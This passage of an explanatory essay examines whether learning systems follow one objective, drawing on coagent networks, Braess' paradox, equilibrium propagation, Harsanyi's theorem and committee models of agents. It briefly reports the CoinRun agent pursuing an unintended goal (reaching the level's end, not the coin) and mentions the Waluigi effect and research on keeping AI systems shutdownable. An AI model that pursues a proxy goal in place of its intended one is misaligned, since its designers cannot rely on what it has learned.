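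Real systems can behave like the lower rows. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Because there is no single objective, neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality. Letcher and colleagues add a correction based on the antisymmetric part, which turns the circle in the bottom row into an inward spiral. In a harder test, where a network had to reproduce 16 clusters of points, ordinary gradient descent failed completely and the corrected version converged quickly. So a designer can get the parts to settle without giving them a common loss.

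The signs of the updates don't matter for the test. In Francioni and colleagues' experiment, the two groups of neurons needed opposite changes, but neither group's gradient depended on the other's activity. Both cross-derivatives were zero, so the updates pass the test.

Cross-derivatives can be unequal merely because some parts learn faster than others. If y in the top row learned from double the loss, the cross-derivatives would be −1 and −2, but halving y's learning rate would make them equal again. Letcher and colleagues describe a wider definition that allows for this by multiplying each part's loss by a positive constant. No positive constants can make the cross-derivatives equal in the middle or bottom row, because they have opposite signs there.

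### Many units, one reward

In backpropagation, all the local updates serve one objective because they are derived from one loss. A network can also follow a single gradient without sending errors backwards, as long as every unit receives the same reward. *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Nota and Thomas, 2020) proves this for networks of units called "coagents". Each coagent picks its output at random, with probabilities that depend on its inputs and weights, and learns from the reward using its own reinforcement learning algorithm.

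Suppose a delivery robot has two such units. The planner picks the right door with probability 0.6, and the gripper holds on to the parcel with probability 0.5. The robot gets a reward of 1 if both succeed and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.3. Each unit has one weight, which sets its log-odds of success.

After every trip, each unit computes the change to its weight that would make its latest choice more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward. For a weight that sets log-odds, the change after a success is 1 minus the probability of success. The planner's update is therefore 0.4 on the 30% of trips that earn a reward and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.12. The true slope of the robot's expected reward with respect to the planner's weight is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.12. For the gripper, both numbers are 0.15. Neither unit's update takes the other unit's choice as an input.

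The proof of the general theorem takes any one unit and holds the weights of all the others fixed. The other units and the outside world then form that unit's environment, with its inputs as the states and its outputs as the actions. Kostas and colleagues show that this is a proper reinforcement learning problem, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that its rewards follow the same probabilities as the robot's. The unit's expected return is therefore the same as the network's. If the unit's updates are unbiased, meaning that on average they match the gradient of its expected return, they also match, on average, its share of the network's gradient. The shares of all the units together make up the whole gradient.

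An earlier version of the theorem, from 2011, had a gap at this point. Its proof covered only two units and didn't show that the environment it defined for each unit was the one that unit actually faced.

The theorem assumes that all units learn from the same reward and that their updates are unbiased. Units must also compute their updates before any weights change, since the proof holds the other units fixed. The 2020 theorem requires that units share no weights, but *Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction. Units may act at different times and speeds. If the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, the gradient goes to zero, so the network reaches a point, not necessarily the best one, where small changes no longer help.

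Another condition is that the update for a choice made at step t includes the discount factor raised to the power t, which gives later choices less weight. Most modern implementations leave this factor out. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, even with one agent and one reward.

The proof uses an agent that earns a reward of 1 only if it makes two correct choices in a row. Without the extra discounting, the weight behind the second choice changes slightly too fast relative to the weight behind the first, so the cross-derivatives differ. This particular failure is harmless because every update still makes the reward more likely.

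The result is much worse in another of their examples. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward should count, and one weight controls the choice in two successive states. Action A gives the higher immediate reward in the first state, but action B gives the higher one in the second, by twice the margin. A correct update would ignore the second state, but the common update gives it full weight and pushes the agent towards always choosing B. The agent's discounted return approaches −1, whereas choosing A would have given 1. Its undiscounted return approaches −99 instead of 99, because choosing B in the second state leads to a large loss later. Nota and Thomas also examined eight papers behind widely used algorithms and found only one that acknowledged the missing factor.

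An update can fail the test and still converge. The temporal-difference update, whose error resembles the dopamine signal, is not generally the gradient of any function. It still converges under standard conditions when it estimates values for a fixed policy as a weighted sum of given features, and the error of the result has a known upper bound. With nonlinear estimates, such as those of a neural network, it can diverge.

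The coagent theorem guarantees the right update on average, but individual updates are noisy because the reward each unit receives also depends on what every other unit did. The noise grows with the number of units. In the 2023 study, a large network of this kind, trained without backpropagation, learned to control a simulated four-legged robot reasonably well, though not as well as the best methods.

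### Units with rewards of their own

Giving each unit its own reward could reduce this noise, but the rewards might lead the units to work against each other. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, study how to choose "private utilities" for many agents so that together they achieve a high "world utility", the designer's measure of the whole system's performance.

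A traffic example shows how private goals can go wrong. Six drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where each driver's delay is 10 times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 plus the number of cars. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83. Then a new road opens that links the two narrow stretches and has a delay of 10 plus the number of cars on it.

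A driver who switches to the new road pays 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, a saving of 2. But the three drivers on the other route now pay 10 more each, and the two who stay on the driver's old route save 1 each, so the total cost goes up by 26. A driver on the other route now pays 93 and can save 1 by switching. The drivers settle with two on each of the three possible paths, where no one can save by switching. Everyone then pays 92 instead of the original 83. This increase in every driver's cost after a road is added is an example of Braess' paradox.

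To avoid such traps, Wolpert and Tumer require the system to be "factored". With everyone else's actions fixed, a change in an agent's action must raise its private utility exactly when it raises the world utility. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives an informal version, in which the overall system benefits whenever a factored utility increases. Giving every agent the world utility satisfies the condition but brings back the noise.

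A difference utility satisfies it with less noise. Each agent receives the world utility minus what it would have been if that agent had taken some fixed action. The agent can't affect the subtracted part, so its private gain always equals the collective's gain. Much of the variation caused by other agents cancels out. With this utility, the driver who switched would lose 26 rather than gain 2.

Wolpert and Tumer tested a learned version of this approach in simulated data networks. When each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic, costs per packet were up to 32% higher than under their method, which almost always avoided Braess' paradox.

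In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert used learning agents, each controlling one faulty measuring device, to choose a subset of devices whose errors cancel out. The agents had difficulty learning when they all received the world utility. The best results came from a difference utility that subtracted the average result over the agent's possible actions. With 1,000 devices, this difference utility outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to 20.

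In a factored system, each agent moves in a direction that helps the whole, though not necessarily at the rate that following a single gradient would produce. The condition also covers only one agent's change at a time. If the robot's planner never picks the right door and its gripper always drops the parcel, improving only one of them produces no deliveries. Each unit can therefore be doing the best it can given the other, even though the robot delivers nothing.

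*Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2022) rewards each inner unit of a network for increasing the size of its outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) instead of for doing well on the task. These weights connect the unit to the units it influences. The output unit still learns from the task reward. If an inner unit's activity helps the output unit choose well, the output unit learns to give it a large weight, and if the activity is random noise, the weight shrinks to zero. So the size of a unit's outgoing weights roughly reflects how useful the unit is.

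Local updates fully serve one training objective when they meet Chung's goal alignment condition, which requires each inner unit to follow a gradient proportional to its share of the gradient of the expected task reward. The condition holds exactly in special cases, such as piecewise linear networks and rewards. In general it holds only approximately, with an error that grows with the square of the size of a unit's outgoing weights.

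Suppose a unit has activity h and one outgoing weight v, and the expected reward is vh − (vh)²/2, which is highest when vh is 1. The slope of the reward with respect to the unit's activity is v − v²h, but Chung's rule follows v − 2v²h. If h is 1 and v is 0.1, these are 0.09 and 0.08, which are nearly equal. If v is 0.8, they are 0.16 and −0.48, so the unit reduces its activity when increasing it would raise the expected reward. The units with the most influence therefore have local objectives that differ most from the network's. Chung suggests a penalty on large weights to limit the problem. In experiments on simple control tasks, the method learned much faster than sending every unit the same reward and slightly slower than backpropagation.

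Private rewards can help even when they aren't guaranteed to match the task. In *Giving Up Control: Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ott (2020) trained artificial neurons to balance a pole on a cart, and also rewarded them for firing, keeping overall activity sparse and predicting which neurons would fire next. Networks with five layers needed about 4,800 attempts on average to reach the target score. With the task reward alone, they had not reached it after 20,000. These are preliminary results from one easy task, but they suggest that adding rewards only loosely related to the task may help, because a perfectly aligned signal may be too noisy to learn from on its own.

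### Local algorithms that follow one loss

Some local learning algorithms avoid this trade-off by using the network's own activity to compute the gradient of a single loss. Equilibrium propagation does this in systems that settle into a stable state, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. The system first settles with only its input present. The algorithm then nudges the output towards the right answer and lets the system settle again. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two states, using only quantities available at that connection. As the nudge shrinks, the updates approach the exact gradient of the loss.

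Predictive coding applies a similar idea to layered networks. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network's "energy" is half the sum of the squared prediction errors.

In the earlier chain of two weights, an input of 1 gives a middle value of 2 and an output of 6, where the right answer is 5. Backpropagation gave gradients of 3 for the first weight and 2 for the second. Without the loss in the energy, both prediction errors settle at 0. If we add 0.01 times the loss and let the middle value and output settle again, the output ends up 0.0091 below what the second weight predicts, and the middle value ends up 0.027 below what the first weight predicts. The middle gap is three times as large because the error is multiplied by the second weight, which is 3, on its way back to the middle value.

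Multiplying each gap by the value that entered its weight, then dividing by 0.01, gives 2.73 and 1.79. With a nudge of 0.001, the results are 2.97 and 1.98. Reducing local errors therefore gives nearly the same gradient as backpropagation.

For a long time, it was unclear whether this works in large networks. Standard predictive coding matches backpropagation in shallow networks but does badly in deeper ones, according to *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), though a combination of changes closed the gap in a 10-layer network. A thesis from the same year, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, reports training networks of more than 100 layers on simple tasks and identifies large datasets as the main challenge. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (Sankar Vinayak E P, 2025) reports that a 13-layer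 network trained with equilibrium propagation reached 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A similar network trained with backpropagation did about as well.

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) combined the two methods to train a 10-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. The best version compared a nudge towards the right answer with an equal nudge away from it, which makes the estimate of the gradient more accurate.

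Kerjan and colleagues also tested a popular alternative called clamping, which holds the output partway towards the right answer and lets the rest of the network adjust. The resulting updates do not generally minimize any function, even when the shift is tiny. Clamping did about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100, a fairly easy set of images, but significantly worse on a reduced-size version of ImageNet. This is one comparison in one kind of network, but it suggests that the lack of a shared objective may matter more as tasks get harder.

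Equilibrium propagation has its own symmetry condition. As the units settle, the effect of one unit on another must equal the effect in the other direction, as with two masses joined by a spring. Many networks violate this condition, including any in which signals travel only forwards.

*Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simplest extension of the method to these systems no longer finds the true gradient, and that its error grows with the antisymmetric part of the interactions. If the interactions are entirely antisymmetric, the update points in exactly the wrong direction and increases the loss. In a network with only forward connections, the method trains only the last layer. Scurria and colleagues add a correction that in effect reverses the direction of each interaction while the system settles after the nudge.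 This restores the exact gradient for very small nudges, so every layer can learn.

A simpler way to keep learning local is to give each layer its own loss. Suppose the first layer of the chain above is also trained to output 5. It then raises its weight of 2, although backpropagation would lower that weight to correct the chain's output. The symmetry test also fails, because the first layer's gradient does not depend on the second weight. One cross-derivative is therefore 0 while the other is 7, and no choice of positive constants can make them equal.

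Learning still settles because the first layer can finish learning without regard to the second, which can then adapt. Here the weights end at 5 and 1, and the output is correct. But an early layer may discard information that a later one needs. If the first layer of a robot's camera software learns only to detect people, it may discard the door numbers that the route planner needs, and no signal from the planner will make the first layer restore them.

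### Natural gradient descent and what it leaves open

The middle row of the table showed that updates can steadily improve a function without being its gradient. Natural gradient descent also changes the gradient, multiplying it by a matrix before each step, which rescales its entries and can mix them together. The matrix must be symmetric and positive definite, which guarantees that the step still goes downhill. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves the converse, that whenever small updates lower some loss, some such matrix turns the gradient of that loss into those updates.

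The proof builds the matrix directly. Let g be the update and d the direction of steepest descent. Since the update lowers the loss, the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, so their product d·g is positive. Define

M = ddᵀ/(d·g) + the sum of uuᵀ over a set of directions u that span everything perpendicular to g

Multiplying M by g removes all the u terms, so Mg = d. The update is therefore the inverse of M times the direction of steepest descent.

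An example for the middle row is the function (x² + y²)/2. At x = 3 and y = 1, its gradient is 3 for x and 1 for y, but the actual updates use 2 and 4 instead. Learning rates of 2/3 for x and 4 for y explain the difference. At x = 1 and y = 3, the updates raise x, although lowering x would reduce the function faster. No positive learning rates can produce that update, but multiplying the gradient by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5/3) can. The matrix has to change as the system learns.

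The theorem covers many kinds of learning. Performance can get worse for a while as long as it improves over some longer period, because the average loss over that period then falls. Shoji and colleagues also apply the theorem to feedback alignment, a method that sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights. The theorem doesn't cover the bottom row of the table, because a system that keeps returning to its starting point can't be lowering any fixed function throughout the cycle.

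Shoji and colleagues take their result to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. The result doesn't show that every effective learner has one objective. The theorem assumes that some loss falls, so it can't be evidence that the learner was built to lower that loss. In the middle row, x's loss is lowest when x equals y, and y's is lowest when x equals −y. The quantity x² + y² falls because of how the two update rules interact, though neither rule contains it.

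The function is not unique either. In the same example, x² + 2y² also falls continuously, and the same learning counts as natural gradient descent on both functions. Yet the two can disagree about which of two states is better. The state x = 1.2, y = 0 is worse than x = 0, y = 1 under x² + y² (1.44 against 1), but better under x² + 2y² (1.44 against 2).

The amount by which the matrix has to distort the gradient is more informative. Shoji and colleagues measure this distortion as the smallest possible ratio of the matrix's largest stretching factor to its smallest. The ratio is 1 if the updates follow the gradient exactly. In the middle row, where the updates are always 45 degrees away from steepest descent on x² + y², it is about 5.8. At 80 degrees it would be about 130. A low ratio for a function specified in advance would be evidence that the updates serve an objective close to that function.

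Even that would be evidence about the learning process, and the trained agent might pursue something else. Many functions improve as an agent learns, whatever it is learning to do. A delivery robot that hits fewer walls after training may have learned to deliver parcels or to stand still. An improvement in the intended objective can be just as ambiguous. The CoinRun agent earned more reward as it trained, but it had learned to run to the end of the level rather than to collect the coin.

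## Can conflicting objectives be combined into one utility function?

An agent's choices may fit one utility function even if its parts learned from unrelated losses. Suppose three modules of the delivery robot learned separately about parcels, battery and close passes. Adding their scores with fixed weights would give one consistent ranking of routes, whereas a majority vote led the robot to cycle among routes. A theorem from welfare economics shows that, under assumptions that look mild, a sum with fixed weights is the only way to combine them.

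### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) proved the theorem for a society of individuals. Pitis's *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies it to the objectives of a single agent.

The theorem assumes that each part has preferences over gambles as well as sure outcomes, and that these preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility. They contain no cycles. If a part prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with a 30% chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place, a condition called independence. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. The whole agent must obey the same axioms. Finally, if every part is indifferent between two options, the whole must be indifferent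 too. This last assumption is Pareto indifference. It follows that

value to the whole = constant + (weight 1 × value to part 1) + (weight 2 × value to part 2) + …

This example shows why the formula has to be a sum. Suppose route A is worth 1 to the parcel module and 0 to the people module, route B is worth 0 to the parcel module and 1 to the people module, and route C is worth 0.5 to both. A coin flip between A and B is also worth 0.5 to each module on average. Both modules are indifferent between the flip and C, so the whole must be too. Under the axioms, the flip's value to the whole is halfway between the values of A and B. C must have the same value, so the whole can't value it more for serving both modules equally.

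Designers often want such a bonus and could get one by multiplying the two modules' scores. If the robot averages each module's score first and then multiplies, the flip and C both get 0.25, but A and B get 0. The robot then prefers the flip to either of its possible results, which violates independence. If it multiplies the scores for each trip and then averages, the flip gets 0 and C gets 0.25, so the robot prefers C to the flip even though neither module does. Researchers who train agents on multiple objectives use both methods. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods each handle such non-linear effects on a single timescale, although one problem can involve several.

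The weights need not be positive, because Pareto indifference allows the whole to prefer the opposite of what one part prefers. Ruling this out requires the stronger assumption that the whole never opposes a preference all its parts share. The weights also don't measure how much each part matters. Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that they cannot be separated from the scale of each part's utility. For example, doubling every number in the parcel module and halving its weight changes none of the robot's choices.

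The theorem also requires all the parts to use the same probabilities. Modules that learned from different data may well disagree about how often the lobby is crowded. Pitis suggests evaluating each part's preferences with the probabilities of the whole agent.

Fixed weights are a demanding requirement because the same weights must apply in every situation and to every plan. A robot can still prioritize its battery more when the charge is low, provided the battery module assigns more value to a percentage point of charge at 5% than at 80%. But if the module assigns every percentage point the same value and the robot raises the module's weight when the charge is low, a route that looks best in the morning may look worse by evening, when the weights have changed, and the robot may abandon its plan halfway through.

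### Work, play and different discount factors

Something similar happens whenever the parts of an agent have different discount factors. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. One part has a discount factor of 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.5 from a day of play. Another part has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets a reward of 0.3 from a day of work. The agent adds the two parts' values with equal weights, as Harsanyi's theorem allows.

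| Plan | Value to play part | Value to work part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. From today's point of view, a second day of play would add 0.25 but lose 0.27 from work. But when tomorrow comes, a day of play is again worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The agent faces the same table, so it plays and plans to start work the next day. It does this every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans, even though neither part's preferences changed.

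Foresight would not help this agent. Even if it predicts that it will play every day from now on, playing today is still worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so it needs some way to commit itself to future choices.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. An agent's preferences are dynamically consistent if, given two plans for tomorrow, it would choose the same one today as it would when tomorrow comes. Suppose each part obeys the expected-utility axioms, is dynamically consistent, and may have any discount factor. Then no way of combining the parts produces a whole that obeys the axioms, is dynamically consistent, respects Pareto indifference and gives every part some influence.

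The proof starts from the fact that, when values are dynamically consistent, the value of a plan is the reward for the next action plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. A utility function that combines several objectives therefore needs its own discount factor, and the proof shows that no single number works, even when the only objectives are work and play.

Suppose two plans both begin tomorrow. In the first, the agent plays for a day and then works forever. In the second, it works for a day and then plays forever. Measured tomorrow, both plans are worth 0.5 to the play part, but the first is worth 2.7 to the work part and the second is worth 0.3. The whole's values for the two plans therefore differ only because of work, by 2.4. Measured today, one step earlier, the work part's difference is multiplied by its discount factor of 0.9, which gives 2.16. The whole's difference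 must shrink in the same proportion, so its discount factor must also be 0.9.

Another comparison is between working for a day and then playing forever, and a gamble with a 10% chance of working forever and a 90% chance of playing forever. Both options are worth 0.3 to the work part, but the first is worth 0.5 to the play part and the gamble is worth 0.9, so this time only play makes a difference. That difference of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2 when measured today, so the whole's discount factor must be 0.5 and cannot also be 0.9.

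If both parts had the same discount factor, the two comparisons would agree and a fixed weighted sum would work. Developers therefore avoid this problem when they train a system on a weighted sum of rewards with one discount factor. Brains may not avoid it, because dopamine neurons in mice appear to discount at different rates.

Economists have found the same difficulty in groups of people. In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv consider people who differ only in their discount factors and must share one stream of consumption. The group's choices can respect unanimity and stay consistent over time only if one person decides everything. Jackson and Yariv add that a single decision maker with several "personalities" must therefore be inconsistent over time. According to *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), voting does not solve the problem, because without a dictator it produces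 intransitive choices, like those of the robot whose modules took a majority vote.

Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, distinguish time consistency from time invariance. Time consistency requires that the best plan today is still the best plan later. Time invariance requires that preferences stay the same if we shift every date by the same amount. For one person with a constant discount factor, the two always go together, but a group can have one without the other. It can keep to its plans if its preferences are allowed to depend on the date.

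### Rewards that depend on history

Pitis's repair uses this freedom by letting the weights change as the agent acts. After each step, the agent multiplies each part's weight by that part's discount factor and divides by the discount factor of the whole. Only the ratio between the weights affects the choice here, so we can leave out the division. Work and play both start with a weight of 1. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play is now worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned.

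The combined reward is non-Markovian, which means the reward for playing depends on what has already happened, even though each part's own reward depends only on the present. The agent only has to remember one extra number for each objective, not its whole history. If we count those numbers as part of the agent's situation, its choices again maximize a single utility function.

A utility function that depends on history could be made to fit any behaviour, but this repair allows only one kind of dependence, in which play loses four ninths of its weight relative to work every day. A tester could check whether it does.

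*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two people who want exactly the same thing and differ only in patience. Alice and Bob jointly own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they each spend $1 million to expand it, each will then earn $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice does best if they expand at once, and Bob does best if they never expand. Their combined value is 13 million if they expand at once, 13.5 million if they never do, and 14.1 million if they wait exactly two years.

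The changing weights explain the two-year wait. Expanding now rather than a year later gains Alice 0.67 million and costs Bob 1.67 million. Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4, and her gain outweighs his loss only when the weight reaches 4. The hotel's manager must know what year it is to carry out this plan. A manager with no memory could expand with a probability of 1/4 each year, but that yields only 13.7 million on average.

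Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent needs no memory beyond a count of its steps, and that a computer can find the best step-counting strategy efficiently unless two discount factors are extremely close. But deciding whether any memoryless strategy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

A drawback of the repair is that the first day's preferences determine everything afterwards, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. After ten days, play has about 0.3% of its original weight relative to work, although the play part values a day of play as much as before. When the parts' discount factors differ, the most patient part also ends up with nearly all the weight. Pitis considers this a strong case against choosing a long-term plan by dynamic consistency alone, since preferences change and later decision makers should not have to carry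 out the wishes of earlier ones.

The repair also leaves the discount factor of the whole undetermined. The ratio between the weights is enough to choose between plans from a given history, but not to compare the values of situations reached through different histories. One option is to use the highest discount factor of any part, and another is to keep the weights summing to 1. Pitis treats the choice as a normative question and leaves it open.

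As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which blends the carried-over weights with fresh ones at every step. A parameter sets the blend, from 0, where the agent follows each day's own preferences, to 1, where it always follows the first day's. Pitis tries this on an agent whose taste shifts over ten days from constant play to an occasional day off. At 0, the agent plays for five days before it settles into playing every tenth day, a plan worth 2.635 by the first day's preferences. At 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then settles into the same routine. That plan is worth 3.105 by the same measure, close to the maximum of 3.2. The agent is slightly inconsistent over time, but its whole future isn't determined by any single day's preferences.

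### Committees with vetoes

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the whole can compare any two options. Without this assumption, the parts need no common scale. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. Its preferences are incomplete, not indifferent, because an indifferent agent would make either swap for free.

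The same rule would stop the delivery robot from repeatedly turning back. Each of its three routes is worse than each of the others on time, battery or close passes, so at least one module would veto any change, and the robot would stay on the route it had already taken.

Nobody can drain money from such a committee by selling it swaps that lead back to where it started, because no member accepts a loss at any step. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. Each option gets a position in a space with one axis per member, and the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. The pizza example needs two axes, and more complicated preferences may need many.

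Committees can also represent agents whose preferences depend on their past. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders accept only deals that don't leave them worse off, so the market as a whole is hard to exploit. Yet at the same prices, it can end up with different holdings, depending on which traders grew rich earlier. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state outside the market's choices, much like the weights that Pitis's agent carries from one day to the next.

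Wentworth's argument covers only sure outcomes. For gambles, a comment on *Why Subagents?* cites a theorem by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. If we drop completeness from the axioms of expected utility, a set of utility functions replaces the single one, and the agent prefers an option only when they all agree. A committee with vetoes accepts a change only if it does not lower the weighted sum of its members' utilities for any choice of non-negative weights, whereas Harsanyi's agent uses one fixed set of weights.

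Incomplete preferences don't prove that an agent contains several parts. Another comment on the post points out that the unanimity rule explains most of the committee's behavior, and a single program that followed the rule would behave the same way. The rule also leaves some choices open. If somebody offers the committee pepperoni or mushroom when it has neither, its preferences don't determine which one it takes.

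### Would a committee become one agent?

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In 2023 he and David Lorell argued that the members have reason to make a deal that turns the committee into something closer to a single utility maximizer. The original argument showed that nobody can pump money out of a committee. But as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* puts it, a utility maximizer must also not pass up free money, and a committee sometimes does.

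Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the example. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least of the three and Lorell likes it most. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza, and somebody offers them anchovy for it and then pepperoni for the anchovy. Wentworth vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza, although both would rather have pepperoni. If Wentworth gives up his veto on the first swap and Lorell gives up his on the second, they get pepperoni and are both better off.

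This deal could be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other, but making part of it random solves the problem. Suppose there are 100 mushroom pizzas and 100 anchovy pizzas. Twenty of the mushroom pizzas will attract an offer of anchovy, and 40 of the anchovy pizzas will attract an offer of pepperoni. Wentworth gives up his veto for certain, and Lorell gives up his with probability one half. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, while 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, which both men prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever both members prefer B to A but the committee has no preference between C and either of them. Only preferences that fit a utility function would then be stable.

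The argument holds only if the members can make and keep such agreements. Contracts can take resources to make and enforce, and members who hide what they want may fail to agree even when a deal would help them all. Two members may also disagree about which offers are likely, so that no probabilities look fair to both.

Elliott Thornley, who has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they can be shut down safely, objected that an agent that looks ahead does not need the contract. It can accept anchovy because it sees that pepperoni will be available next, and its preferences can stay incomplete. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni without knowing it, so it has no reason to change. The remaining case is a short-sighted agent shaped by something far-sighted, for which Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer, evolution and gradient descent. Thornley grants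 that such a process might complete the agent's preferences, but notes that this reduces missed opportunities only if some sequences of offers are more common than others. Whether training pushes an agent towards one utility function may therefore depend on the situations it meets in training.

### A network as a pool of sub-agents

The committee arguments concern agents in general. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) develop a version for neural networks in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability, so the agent favours the outcomes it makes likely. They choose the logarithm because standard training raises the log-probability that a language model gives to its training text.

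Lee and colleagues combine sub-agents with a logarithmic pool. For each outcome, the pool raises each sub-agent's probability to the power of that sub-agent's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they sum to 1 across outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the sub-agents' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Many networks do something similar in their last layer, where they add up scores before converting them into probabilities. Any sub-agent can also in effect veto an outcome by assigning it zero probability, because the pool then assigns it zero too.

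A member gains from pooling if its average utility is higher when the pool picks the outcomes than when the member picks them alone. With only two possible outcomes, the members can't all gain. Suppose one member gives the lobby a probability of 0.6 and the yard 0.4, while another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, the pool gives the lobby 0.71. The first member gains about 0.04, because the pool chooses its favourite more often than the member would alone. The second member loses about 0.12, because the pool chooses its favourite less often. The pool's probability for an outcome always lies between the two members' probabilities, so the pool can't favour that outcome more strongly than both members do. If the members favour different outcomes, both lose.

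With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose both members give the lobby a probability of 0.899, but one gives the corridor 0.1 and the yard 0.001, and the other does the reverse. The logarithmic pool gives the lobby 0.978 and the corridor and the yard 0.011 each. Each member gains about 0.13 because they agree on the lobby and each nearly rules out the other's second choice.

An ordinary average of the same probabilities makes both members worse off by about 0.23. Averaging amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide, so each member often gets an outcome to which it assigns almost no probability. Lee and colleagues prove that under averaging, if any member gains, another loses.

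Logarithmic pooling can't reconcile every group either. In some groups, at least one member loses no matter which positive weights the pool uses. When a member that gains from pooling is itself a pool of smaller members, one of those smaller members may still lose. For example, a person might benefit from joining a productive team even though the part of them that wants to sleep does not.

The relevance of these results to goals depends on whether log-probability is a good measure of utility. A member's average utility is highest when the pool always picks that member's most likely outcome. So a member can "gain" merely because the pool's probabilities are more concentrated than its own, which is a strange kind of benefit for a sub-agent that is unsure what will happen or wants some variety.

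Lee and colleagues use their model to explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model towards a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. Suppose training gives a helpful member more weight, but the behaviour of the whole must stay close to what it was. If no other helpful member loses weight, members that pull in the opposite direction must gain some to offset the change. The result depends on this limit, because no offset is needed if training can change the behaviour of the whole as much as the helpful member pushes it.

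The theorems don't establish that a real network contains these members. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct members, so the fact that a network's distribution can be split is not evidence that the network has separate parts. Lee and colleagues accept that the members in their model need not match any circuit or persona in a trained network. Researchers would have to test for a match by locating the members inside the network and changing them one at a time, as Mini and colleagues did with the channels that tracked the cheese.

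## How do animals with competing drives settle on one action?

A thirsty mouse that finds a predator beside the only water can't drink and hide at the same time. Its brain may contain separate systems for thirst and danger, but they control the same body, so something has to settle the conflict before the mouse acts.

The brain could settle conflicts between drives at several points. It might merge all the animal's needs into one reward and learn from that. It might learn separate action values for each need, then compare them. Or separate systems might each prepare an action and compete for control of the muscles, with no common scale. Where the brain settles the conflict affects whether the animal makes the same trade-offs from one situation to the next.

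### One reward from many needs

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory of how the first option could work. Each need has a set point, such as a certain level of water in the body. The animal's "drive" is a single number that grows as its needs move away from their set points, and an outcome's reward is how much it lowers the drive.

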